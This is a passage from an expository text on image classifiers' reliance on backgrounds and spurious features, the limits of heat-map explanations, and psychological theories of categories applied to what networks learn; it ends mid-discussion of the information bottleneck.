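Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Cutting leaves rough edges that can cause errors by themselves, so they compared two sets of pictures that both have these edges, one with random backgrounds and one with backgrounds from other pictures of the same class.

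The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the nine classes. Guessing would give 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

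The two networks are equally accurate on unaltered pictures, but changing the class of the background lowers the accuracy of one by 6 points and the other by 14. Xiao and colleagues could not explain this difference. Training on more detailed classes reduced the drop in accuracy by only 2.3 points, and training on more pictures barely changed it.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached 40% to 50% accuracy on new pictures. Some of this accuracy may come from the object, because the filled-in area can reveal how large the object was. A network trained on objects against a black background still classified 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

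For 87.5% of objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched many backgrounds for each object. They also estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it counts pictures that the network classified correctly when whole but got wrong when the object was on a random background. Rough edges around the object or a misleading background can also cause such errors.

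The more accurate networks of the time were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background changed. People also use backgrounds, especially when an object is blurred or distorted, so Xiao and colleagues do not conclude that networks should ignore them.

### Core and spurious features

Background swaps treat everything outside the object as one thing. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for the individual features that networks use. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. By this definition, stable context and shortcuts are both spurious.

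In one study, researchers took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and, for each of 232 ImageNet classes, chose the five neurons, or features, in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score on average. Crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated each neuron most, heat maps of where it responded, and copies of the pictures altered to activate it more. Five workers judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided. By this test, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, including all five for space bar, miniskirt and seat belt.

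To test other networks, Singla and Feizi ranked the class's pictures by how strongly they activated each neuron, took the top 65, and added mild noise where the neuron responded. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

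A network that relies on water to recognize ducks is using mostly stable context, because ducks swim wherever they live. The reliance would matter for a duck on a lawn. A test that reveals this reliance can't distinguish the network from one that relies on a photographer's watermark.

In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This comparison is lenient, because a class counts if just one spurious feature matters a lot and one core feature matters little. Across four standard networks, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on core regions. But Singla and Feizi tested each feature on pictures chosen because it was strong in them, so the spurious regions were unusually prominent.

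*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the annotations to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The workers found at least one spurious feature for 357 of them. One neuron, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski, but core for volcano and valley. A network that has learned to recognise mountains for one class can easily use them for another.

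The researchers then tested 42 networks. Vision transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures with captions, were highly susceptible to these features when they classified pictures without further training on the labels. The newer designs had not solved the problem, despite the encouraging trend that Xiao and colleagues saw. Networks with the same accuracy on clean pictures also differed greatly in accuracy when noise covered everything outside the core regions.

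Adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, although it also gives them cleaner gradients. A clean heat map therefore doesn't mean that a network relies less on the background. However, the spurious features tested came from the neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet, so the test may be biased towards features that such networks use.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a data set in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). It contained 408 positive images, many of them from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital.

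Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the edges of the image and the letters that label the body's left or right side. The edges depended on how the patient was positioned, and the style of the letters differed between the two sources.

The researchers edited the images to test whether the networks used these marks. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds. As with the horse photographs, the heat maps suggested which features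 to test, and the edits showed that the networks used them.

Networks trained on a second data set also did well on images like those they were trained on and badly on the first data set. This happened even though the second set's positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, which should have made their backgrounds less likely to predict the class.

Good results at another hospital don't rule out shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets. If more men than women test positive at both places, a network that partly detects sex will look accurate at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

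Researchers can also search the data directly for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains networks that can each detect only one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast, to separate positive from negative images. If one succeeds, the data contain that shortcut. This happened with COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not with three collections curated by medical professionals. The method doesn't need heat maps, but it finds only the kinds of difference that researchers choose to test.

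### Do heat maps help people find shortcuts?

There is some evidence that explanations help people notice when a classifier relies on the background. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, no comparison group saw the predictions twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow simply because they looked again.

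*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a case from practice in which a Grad-CAM map of a chest X-ray showed developers that their network relied heavily on a letter "R" in the corner to detect COVID-19.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study with 54 people. They also trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo with 97% accuracy, and its heat maps clearly marked the backgrounds.

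In the study, participants acted as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

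Most participants noticed that the background model's heat maps marked unexpected places, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people don't reliably reject such a model. The two-point gap in ratings for two of the methods still suggests that the maps helped. But every participant saw a heat map, so the ratings don't show what people would have decided without one.

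*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that comparison. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible artefacts in the training data. They compared a control condition that showed only the predictions with three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, and scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-supplied concept.

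| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective for uninformed participants, because none led them to reject the faulty model. This criterion is strict, since heat maps did lower the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model at 4. But a rating of 3 means the participant is undecided, and an undecided engineer may still release the model. Even informed participants rejected the faulty model only when they saw TCAV scores.

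The maps were also unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures in which an artefact (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) appeared only with one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the artefact to other pictures changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

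They then showed pictures with the artefact to both kinds of network. The next table gives each heat map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
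| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the maps resembled the tag almost equally whether or not the network relied on it, and the gradient map resembled it more for the sound network. This agrees with the watermark experiment on cats and dogs, where conspicuous marks received attribution regardless of what the network had learned. Large areas that are blank in both maps may account for some of the similarity, but they can't explain why the maps for the faulty and sound networks look so alike.

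An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have no pictures that contain it. On clean pictures, maps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was 0.64 to 0.75. The maps did differ, since values below 0.4 indicate only weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, but the researchers take these results to mean that the maps give no warning. The engineer can't tell from a difference what is wrong, and maps from two sound networks might differ as much. The blurred background was the hardest artefact, and no heat map method detected it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there.

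*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) responds to this study, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective after all. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. Whether people can use an explanation is a separate question. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a user study by Alqaraawi and others found that layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its answers on new images.

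### Distractors in newer models

Newer vision-language models give written answers to questions about pictures, and some write out their reasoning first. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested four open models of this kind. They took 4,050 of Xiao's pictures and used an image generator to add one to four objects, leaving the original object unchanged. Some added objects fitted the class, such as a bird cage beside a bird. Others suggested a different class, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, and others, such as a television, had no strong link to the class.

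Accuracy fell as the number of added objects grew. Objects that suggested another class reduced it most, much like the contextual distractors of Nagarajan and colleagues, while objects that fitted the class reduced it little or not at all. These models therefore still use context as evidence for the class.

The models' written reasoning gives a clue to how this happens. When objects were added, the models mentioned about as many visual details as before, but more of those details described the added objects, and accuracy was lower when their share was higher. Asking the models to focus on the main object and its features reduced the drop in accuracy. It also helped on Waterbirds, a benchmark that puts land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds.

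According to Bae and colleagues, Gema and others found in 2025 that irrelevant text or code in a prompt made language models reason for longer and answer less accurately. Bae's team tested whether objects added to pictures have the same effect by sampling five answers to each question and comparing the shorter ones with the longer ones. The added objects lowered accuracy at every length but did not make the reasoning noticeably longer.

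They repeated the test with diagrams from mathematics problems. Irrelevant sentences in the question made the reasoning longer and the answers worse, as in language models. Handwritten formulas added to the diagrams lowered accuracy with little change in length, so the effect on length depended on whether the distraction was in the image or the prompt.

A bird cage can be legitimate evidence of a bird, so using it may be reasonable until the object itself is in clear view. But failing to ignore a superfluous sentence in a mathematics problem is a mistake, because the sentence is never evidence for the answer. The four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger systems now in use.

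### Training models to look at the object

Making backgrounds uninformative during training can reduce a network's reliance on them. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell. We would expect this trade-off, since the three-cue classifier also loses accuracy without its context wherever context predicts the class.

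Singla and colleagues instead added noise outside the core regions during training and penalised the gradient there. Accuracy rose by 12 points on pictures with noise outside the core regions and by 0.58 points on clean pictures. The larger gain is partly due to training on the same kind of noise used in the test. They acknowledge that spurious features can be useful. For example, the flame of a burning match can hide the match completely, and is then the best evidence that a match is there. They therefore designed their method to return to ordinary training when a picture's core region is absent or unknown.

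Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, use a heat map itself as the training signal for a vision-language model. Their data contain 8,080 questions about pictures, each with a box that marks the region relevant to the answer. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + \frac{\text{saliency inside the box}}{\text{saliency in the whole picture}}$$

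"Saliency" here means an attribution that traces the picture's influence through the written reasoning to the answer. Each answer receives a reward of 0 or 1 for accuracy and another for format, and training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Gong and colleagues report better task performance and reasoning that is more faithful to the picture.

Suppose a model must name the type of vehicle in a picture of a ship mostly hidden by fog, and the box contains only the ship. A correct answer based mainly on the water, with 10% of its saliency inside the box, scores 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. A wrong answer with 90% inside scores 0 + 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The correct answer still scores higher, but the saliency term reduces its lead from 1 to 0.2.

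When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of the saliency share. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers have 50% of their saliency inside the box and four have 52%, they get values of −1 and +1, the same as if the shares were 10% and 90%. On questions the model already answers well, training therefore keeps discouraging it from using context, even when the context is stable. Drawing the box around the water as well would prevent this, but then someone has to decide in advance which context is legitimate.

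A higher share also doesn't prove that the model uses less context. The attribution counts only each patch's direct contribution to the words. Gong and colleagues accept that other methods may be more faithful, though theirs did well when they deleted the pixels it ranked highest. Patches exchange information inside the model before it writes the answer, so the patches that show the ship can carry information about the water. Training could therefore move the saliency into the box while the answer still depends on what lies outside it. To test this, we could replace the water with grass and compare how often the answer changes before and after training.

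## What members of a category have in common

A network that relies on the dog instead of the grass may still not have learned what dogs have in common. Having "the concept of dog" can mean being able to tell dogs from other things, or having a description that fits dogs in general, and a network can have the ability without the description. What the description would look like depends on what makes a group of things a category, and philosophers and psychologists have given several answers.

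### Four accounts of a category

On the classical account, every category has a definition, a list of features that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. Medin and Schaffer point out in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) that every member would then be an equally good example, since each has all the defining features. Dogs may be definable this way by descent, but a photograph doesn't show an animal's ancestors.

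Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that no feature is common to everything we call a game. Instead, he saw "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" (quoted in Manser, *Games and Family Resemblances*). He called these similarities family resemblances, because relatives may resemble one another in build, eye colour or gait without all sharing any one trait. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, thinks the idea is misconceived and should be dropped, though he doesn't dispute that only various similarities unite games.

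In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) put the idea in a testable form. If letters stand for features, a family resemblance is a set of items such as AB, BC, CD and DE, in which each item shares a feature with another but no feature is common to all. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories, such as fruit, vehicles and weapons. Four categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and two had none. Three of those four attributes were also true of many things outside the category. For example, people eat all 20 fruits, but they also eat bread.

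The researchers then weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, and added up the weights of each member's attributes. The totals closely matched other people's ratings of how typical each member was, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people insist a category has a common feature, even when they can't name one, because they are thinking of its best examples. Anyone who checks a network's explanations only on typical dogs could likewise wrongly conclude that all dogs have a feature in common.

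According to the prototype account, which centers on typical members, people form an impression of a category's central tendency and judge new things by how close they are to it. Medin and Schaffer cite experiments in which people classified a category's central pattern, which they had never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on.

Their own theory does without the central tendency. People store individual examples, or exemplars, and a new item $x$ tends to remind them of similar ones. The probability that they place it in category A depends on how similar it is to the exemplars of each category:

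$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \text{sim}(x, a)}{\sum_{e} \text{sim}(x, e)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all stored exemplars $e$ in every category. The similarity of two items is the product of one number between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. In one of their examples, category A contains 1110 and 1010, category B contains 0001 and 1100, and the new item is 1101. If the number is 0.2 for every feature, the new item's similarities to these four exemplars are 0.04, 0.008, 0.04 and 0.2, so the probability of B is 0.24/0.288, or 83%.

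Because the numbers are multiplied, one close match counts for more than several moderate ones. An item that differs from one exemplar in a single feature and from another in three scores 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, while one that differs from both in two features scores only 0.08. A single difference can also outweigh many similarities. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but if the number for being alive is 0, the product is also 0.

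In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer's theory fitted people's judgements better than theories that add up evidence from separate features, including prototype theory. Typicality ratings don't show which theory is right, because *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores how a sum of similarities to remembered examples could account for them too. Rosch and Mervis give the example of a retriever seeming a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese. It may seem so because it resembles more of the dogs we remember, even if we have never stored an average dog.

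Each account gives an explanation something different to look for:

| Account | What an explanation of "dog" should contain |
|---|---|
| Definition | Features that every dog has and that nothing else has in combination |
| Family resemblance | Many features, with the dogs that share each one |
| Prototype | A typical dog, and the distance of this picture from it |
| Stored exemplars | The most similar training pictures, both of dogs and of other things |

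A heat map of one picture can't show any of these, since they all involve other dogs. There may also be no sharp boundary to find. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a named category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their answers between sessions. Such doubts don't appear in a training set, because each picture has a definite label.

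### Common features and distinguishing features

Suppose a data set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, and these features appear in the following shares of pictures:

| Feature | Dogs | Cats | Cue validity for "dog" | Accuracy using this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two visible eyes | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Watermark | 20% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Long muzzle | 80% | 10% | 89% | 85% |

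Rosch and Mervis define a feature's cue validity as its frequency in the category divided by its total frequency across all the categories being compared. The eyes are common but don't help identify the class. The watermark appears only with dogs, but four dogs in five don't have it. The muzzle is both common and distinguishing, which is what people usually hope an explanation will find.

Training rewards a classifier only for distinguishing. With equally common classes, the best possible classifier computes

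$$P(\text{dog} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{dog})}{p(x \mid \text{dog}) + p(x \mid \text{cat})}$$

where $p(x \mid \text{dog})$ is how likely the picture $x$ is among dogs. If the eyes are independent of the other features within each class, their probability is a factor in every term and cancels. The network can then be perfect at its task without registering that dogs have eyes. It may still use the eyes, for instance to locate the muzzle, but nothing in the labels requires it to.

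A network with only these two classes may not need a description of both. It could respond to long muzzles and label every other image a cat, even a picture of a teapot. Carter and colleagues found that scattered pixels were sufficient for a confident answer. Those pixels also separate classes without describing them in terms a person would recognise.

Which features distinguish dogs also depends on the other classes. If trucks replace the cats, the eyes have a cue validity of 100%, and using them alone gives 97.5% accuracy. If the classes are breeds of dog, the features that all dogs share become useless again. Rosch and Mervis similarly point out that a kitchen chair shares most of its attributes with a living-room chair, so those attributes are poor cues for telling the two apart.

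They also found that the more typical a member was of its category, the less readily people assigned it to other categories, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.83. If everyday categories form around features that members share and that set them apart from other categories, a network that learns to tell the categories apart will often pick up what their members share. But that depends on which categories the data set includes and how people collected the pictures. The watermarks on the horse photographs show how easily a distinguishing feature can come from the collection rather than the category.

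### Why pixels are the wrong unit

Averaging photographs of dogs to find what they have in common blurs the shared structure, because that structure changes position, orientation and size from one photograph to the next.

Take a row of ten pixels whose ends join to form a ring. In class A, two adjacent pixels are white. In class B, two pixels are white with one black pixel between them. The pair can start anywhere, with equal probability. Every pixel is then white in 20% of the pictures of either class, so both averages are the same uniform grey, and no pixel is informative by itself. Yet the classes are easy to separate by counting the white pixels whose right-hand neighbour is also white:

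$$\sum_i x_i x_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in class A} \\ 0 & \text{in class B} \end{cases}$$

The members of class A share a relation between neighbouring pixels, which can occur anywhere in the picture. A convolutional network can detect this relation because it applies the same small filter at every position. A heat map of one picture would mark two white pixels whichever class the picture belonged to, and a viewer who saw only the marks couldn't tell that the class depended on their spacing.

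The average of a category's members can be recognisable when their shapes line up. Rosch and Mervis report earlier experiments in which people could recognise the averaged shape of objects at what they call the basic level, such as "chair" or "car", where members look broadly alike. To line up the dogs in ordinary photographs, someone would first have to find them and match parts such as their noses from one photograph to another.

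### Class patterns in wavelets

Wavelets, which record detail by position and scale, capture some of the arrangement that single pixels miss. Yousefzadeh and Huang (2020), in *Using Wavelets and Spectral Methods to Study Patterns in Image-Classification Datasets*, used them to look for patterns that belong to particular classes in CIFAR-10. They put the wavelet coefficients of each class $i$ into a matrix $D_i$, with one row per picture, and factored all the matrices using a single set of patterns $V$:

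$$D_i = U_i \Sigma_i V$$

$U_i$ gives the amount of each pattern in each picture, and $\Sigma_i$ gives each pattern's strength in the class. A pattern that is strong for dogs and weak for cats is specific to dogs.

When they compared cats with dogs, they found many patterns specific to one or the other. The strongest dog pattern contributed a good deal to some dog pictures and little to any cat picture. But many dog pictures had hardly any of it and contained other dog patterns instead. In the earlier table, this pattern would be closer to the watermark than to the muzzle. If the other dog patterns are similar, the dogs are related by family resemblance, at least when the pictures are described this way.

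When the researchers analysed all ten classes together, trucks and cars shared many strong patterns, which would help separate road vehicles from animals but not trucks from cars. With randomly assigned labels, the strengths of the patterns became almost equal across classes, so the method alone did not produce the differences seen under the correct labels. Randomising only 20% of the labels changed little.

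This analysis describes the data, and Yousefzadeh and Huang leave what networks do with such patterns to future work. It also only partly solves the problem of movement, because each wavelet coefficient belongs to a particular place in the picture. If a dog moves to the left, the coefficients that describe it change. So a pattern may be missing from many dog images partly because of where the dogs are, not how they look.

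In *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets*, Yousefzadeh (2020) grouped whole pictures by their wavelet coefficients and found much the same near-duplicates that earlier researchers had found with a trained network. Beyond the near-duplicates, members of a class could be very unlike each other. Among the aquarium fish of CIFAR-100, the average structural similarity between two pictures was 0.088, where 1 means identical, and the fish didn't form any large groups. Pictures from different classes could look much alike, such as a maple and an oak, or a whale and a seal.

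Yousefzadeh also examined a network that made only 65 mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. It correctly classified some cats that were closer to the training pictures of dogs than to those of cats, and it mistook one cat for a dog even though the three most similar training pictures were all cats. So the network doesn't simply compare whole pictures by their wavelets. An exemplar account would need a different measure of similarity, probably one based on the features computed in the network's later layers.

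In another test, he blended one training picture into another of the same class. When the pictures were similar, a standard network's answer stayed the same along the way. When they were very dissimilar, the answer changed to another class and then back, as if the class consisted of separate regions. But halfway through such a blend, the two pictures are superimposed and may not look like either fish, and a different path between them might stay within the class.

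### The picture that maximises a score

Researchers who study trained networks use "concept" in several ways. One is the class itself, as the network represents it, which they try to make visible by searching for an input that the network assigns to the class as confidently as possible. Montavon and colleagues call the result a prototype and write the search as

$$\max_x\ \log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

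where $c$ is the class and the second term keeps pixel values close to zero, which usually stands for grey. The resulting pictures are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour, and often look unnatural.

Such a prototype need not be typical. Suppose dogs and cats differ only in muzzle length, which averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The probability of "dog" keeps rising with muzzle length, so without the penalty the prototype's muzzle would grow without limit. The best length is about 1.1 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 2.0 with $\lambda = 0.01$, so the prototype depends on a setting unrelated to dogs. If the eyes don't affect the probability, the penalty removes them from the prototype.

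Montavon and colleagues describe fixing this by replacing the penalty with $\log p(x)$, a model of how likely a picture is in general. By Bayes' rule, the search then finds the most likely picture within the class. In the example, the muzzle length becomes exactly 1, and the eyes reappear because pictures of dogs and cats usually contain them. On handwritten digits, their network classified all the prototypes with full certainty, but only those made with a density model or a picture generator looked like real digits.

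The better-looking picture is harder to interpret, though, because its eyes come from the density model and nothing in the picture shows that the classifier ignores them. Montavon and colleagues warn that a density model fitted too closely to the data can hide a network's failures, while one fitted too loosely allows prototypes far from any real example. They also note that a class may have several peaks, in which case no single prototype represents it.

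### Groups of segments

Another approach, in *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), treats a concept as a group of pixels that represents an important part of a class. A concept should be easy to understand, internally consistent, distinct from other concepts and necessary for predicting the class. The software divides the training pictures of a class into segments, passes the segments through the network and groups those that produce similar activations. It then uses TCAV scores, which rely on a direction in the network's activations for each concept, to discard groups with no reliable influence on the class.

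Grouping by activations handles differences in position much better than averaging does, because an ear on the left of one picture can be grouped with an ear on the right of another. It also allows comparisons between classes. Huang and colleagues found a "white fur" concept for both white wolves and Samoyeds, a breed of white dog. White fur is common in both classes, so it doesn't help distinguish them from each other, but it does distinguish both from fire engines. They suggest that a shared "snowy background" could also explain why a network mistakes Samoyeds for wolves, although snow isn't part of either animal.

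Necessity is the hardest requirement to meet. Neither the muzzle nor the ears are necessary if either is enough to identify a dog. The TCAV filter doesn't test for necessity, since a class score can respond to a concept that the network could classify images without. A segment can only represent something that has an area. In the ring of ten pixels, both classes consist of white and black pieces and differ in their spacing, which a segment can't represent.

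### Labelled regions and correct answers

People can also choose the concepts in advance. *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Xie, Sarker and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of scenes in which people had outlined and named the objects. Each named object was an "input concept", and the researchers asked whether a network that recognises these concepts well also classifies scenes well. They tested AlexNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) after training it to recognise 16 kinds of scene with 74.9% accuracy.

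A feature map is the set of responses that one filter gives across a picture. For each object, an algorithm chose a combination of the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer, then compared the pixels $D$ that activated those maps with the object's outline $M$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|M \cap D|}{|M \cup D|}$$

A score of 1 would be a perfect match. In one bedroom, the bed scored 0.80 and the stairs 0.23. Across 800 pictures and 370 concepts, the average score was 0.32.

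The correlation between a scene type's average score and the network's accuracy on it was only 0.187. Airport terminals show one possible reason. The network recognised their floors and ceilings well, and these appeared in at least 45 of the 50 pictures, but many other indoor scenes have them too. It also recognised armchairs and shops, which are more distinctive of airports, but each appeared in only one picture.

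Xie and colleagues therefore separated exclusive concepts, which occur in few scene types, from generic ones, which occur in many and which they call "misleading". They left out concepts that were rare within a scene type. Accuracy was higher where the network recognised the exclusive concepts well (a correlation of 0.454) and lower where it recognised the generic ones well (−0.528). However, they tried many cutoffs for "few" and "rare" and reported the correlations for the pair of cutoffs that gave the strongest combined result, so the reported p-values of 0.078 and 0.036 overstate the evidence.

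The weak overall correlation of 0.187 is also uncertain, since with 16 scene types it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.62. The score also favours large objects. If a floor fills 60% of a picture, feature maps that respond everywhere score 0.6 for it without recognising anything. The algorithm also used the object's outline to choose new maps for each picture, so a high score doesn't establish that the network has a stable representation of the object. Xie and colleagues propose covering objects up to see whether the network's answer changes, which would test the objects' influence more directly.

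### A category with no visible part in common

Dogs at least have similar bodies. Toys are a harder test, since what unites them is that people make them to play with, and a camera can't record that. Four toys might have these visible features:

| Toy | Visible features |
|---|---|
| Toy car | Wheels, bright plastic |
| Plastic doll | Bright plastic, face |
| Teddy bear | Face, plush |
| Plush ball | Plush, round shape |

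Each toy shares a feature with the next, but the car and the teddy bear share none. Real categories can be this loose. The five least typical weapons in Rosch and Mervis's study were poison, scissors, words, a foot and a screwdriver, and they had no attributes in common.

Searching for the picture with the highest "toy" score would give odd results. If the network counts the five features, each toy scores 2, but a round plush object with wheels, a face and bright plastic scores 5, so the prototype is not a real toy. If the network detects any of the four pairs, all four toys score equally well and the search returns whichever it reaches first. Montavon and colleagues suggest using several prototypes for classes with several peaks. That would be more accurate here, but it wouldn't explain why the toys belong together.

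Grouping segments would produce wheels, faces and patches of plush. Each group is coherent and easy to understand, but most toys lack any given one, so none is necessary for the class. Labelled regions have a similar problem, since a region labelled "wheel" also occurs on real vehicles and one labelled "toy" gives only the class name.

Comparison with stored exemplars works best for toy cars, because a new toy car only has to resemble other toy cars. But it also resembles real cars, just as a mannequin resembles a person, so one difference has to override all the similarities. In a photograph, that difference may be the car's size compared with the hand or chair leg beside it, in which case the surroundings are legitimate evidence about the object.

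They also make a shortcut possible. Suppose 70% of the toys in a training set lie on a playroom carpet and 5% of the other objects do. The carpet would be a good cue to the class, and probably more common among the toys than any feature in the table. A method that looks for what the toy pictures share would probably rank it first.

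## How irrelevant variation distorts concepts found inside a network

A network can classify images well without discarding any information about them, and whatever remains in a layer can distort the concepts that researchers find there. For example, a network that recognizes toys may still represent the playroom carpet in its last layers. Its activations may therefore be no better than the pixels for finding what toys have in common.

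### Layers that discard nothing

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a network whose layers can all run backwards. Each step splits the activations into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and computes

$$x' = \tilde{x}, \qquad \tilde{x}' = x + F(\tilde{x})$$

where $F$ is a stack of ordinary convolutional layers. Suppose the halves are 3 and 2, and $F$ squares its input. The step gives 2 and 3 + 4 = 7. To reverse it, we square the 2 and subtract the result from 7, which returns the 3. $F$ itself doesn't have to be reversible, since 2 and −2 have the same square.

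| Network | Error on ImageNet | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, a partly reversible design | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wide version | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, narrow version | 26.7% | 29 million |

Each layer of the narrow version holds 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture. Only the final step, which averages over positions and computes the class scores, loses information. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the layers still gradually moved pictures of the same class closer together and made the classes easier to separate with a linear function.

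This proves that a network doesn't need to discard irrelevant information, though ordinary networks may still do so. A layer may also contain information that doesn't affect the answer. If the final weights are zero along the direction that represents the carpet, the carpet doesn't change the toy score, but anyone who analyses the layer will still find it.

### Does training compress the input?

In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a good layer acts as an "information bottleneck", which keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. Mutual information, $I(X;T)$, measures how much knowing the activations $T$ reduces uncertainty about the input $X$. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that $I(X;T)$ rises during training, as the network fits the labels, and then falls. They linked this fall, called compression,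 to good performance on new data.

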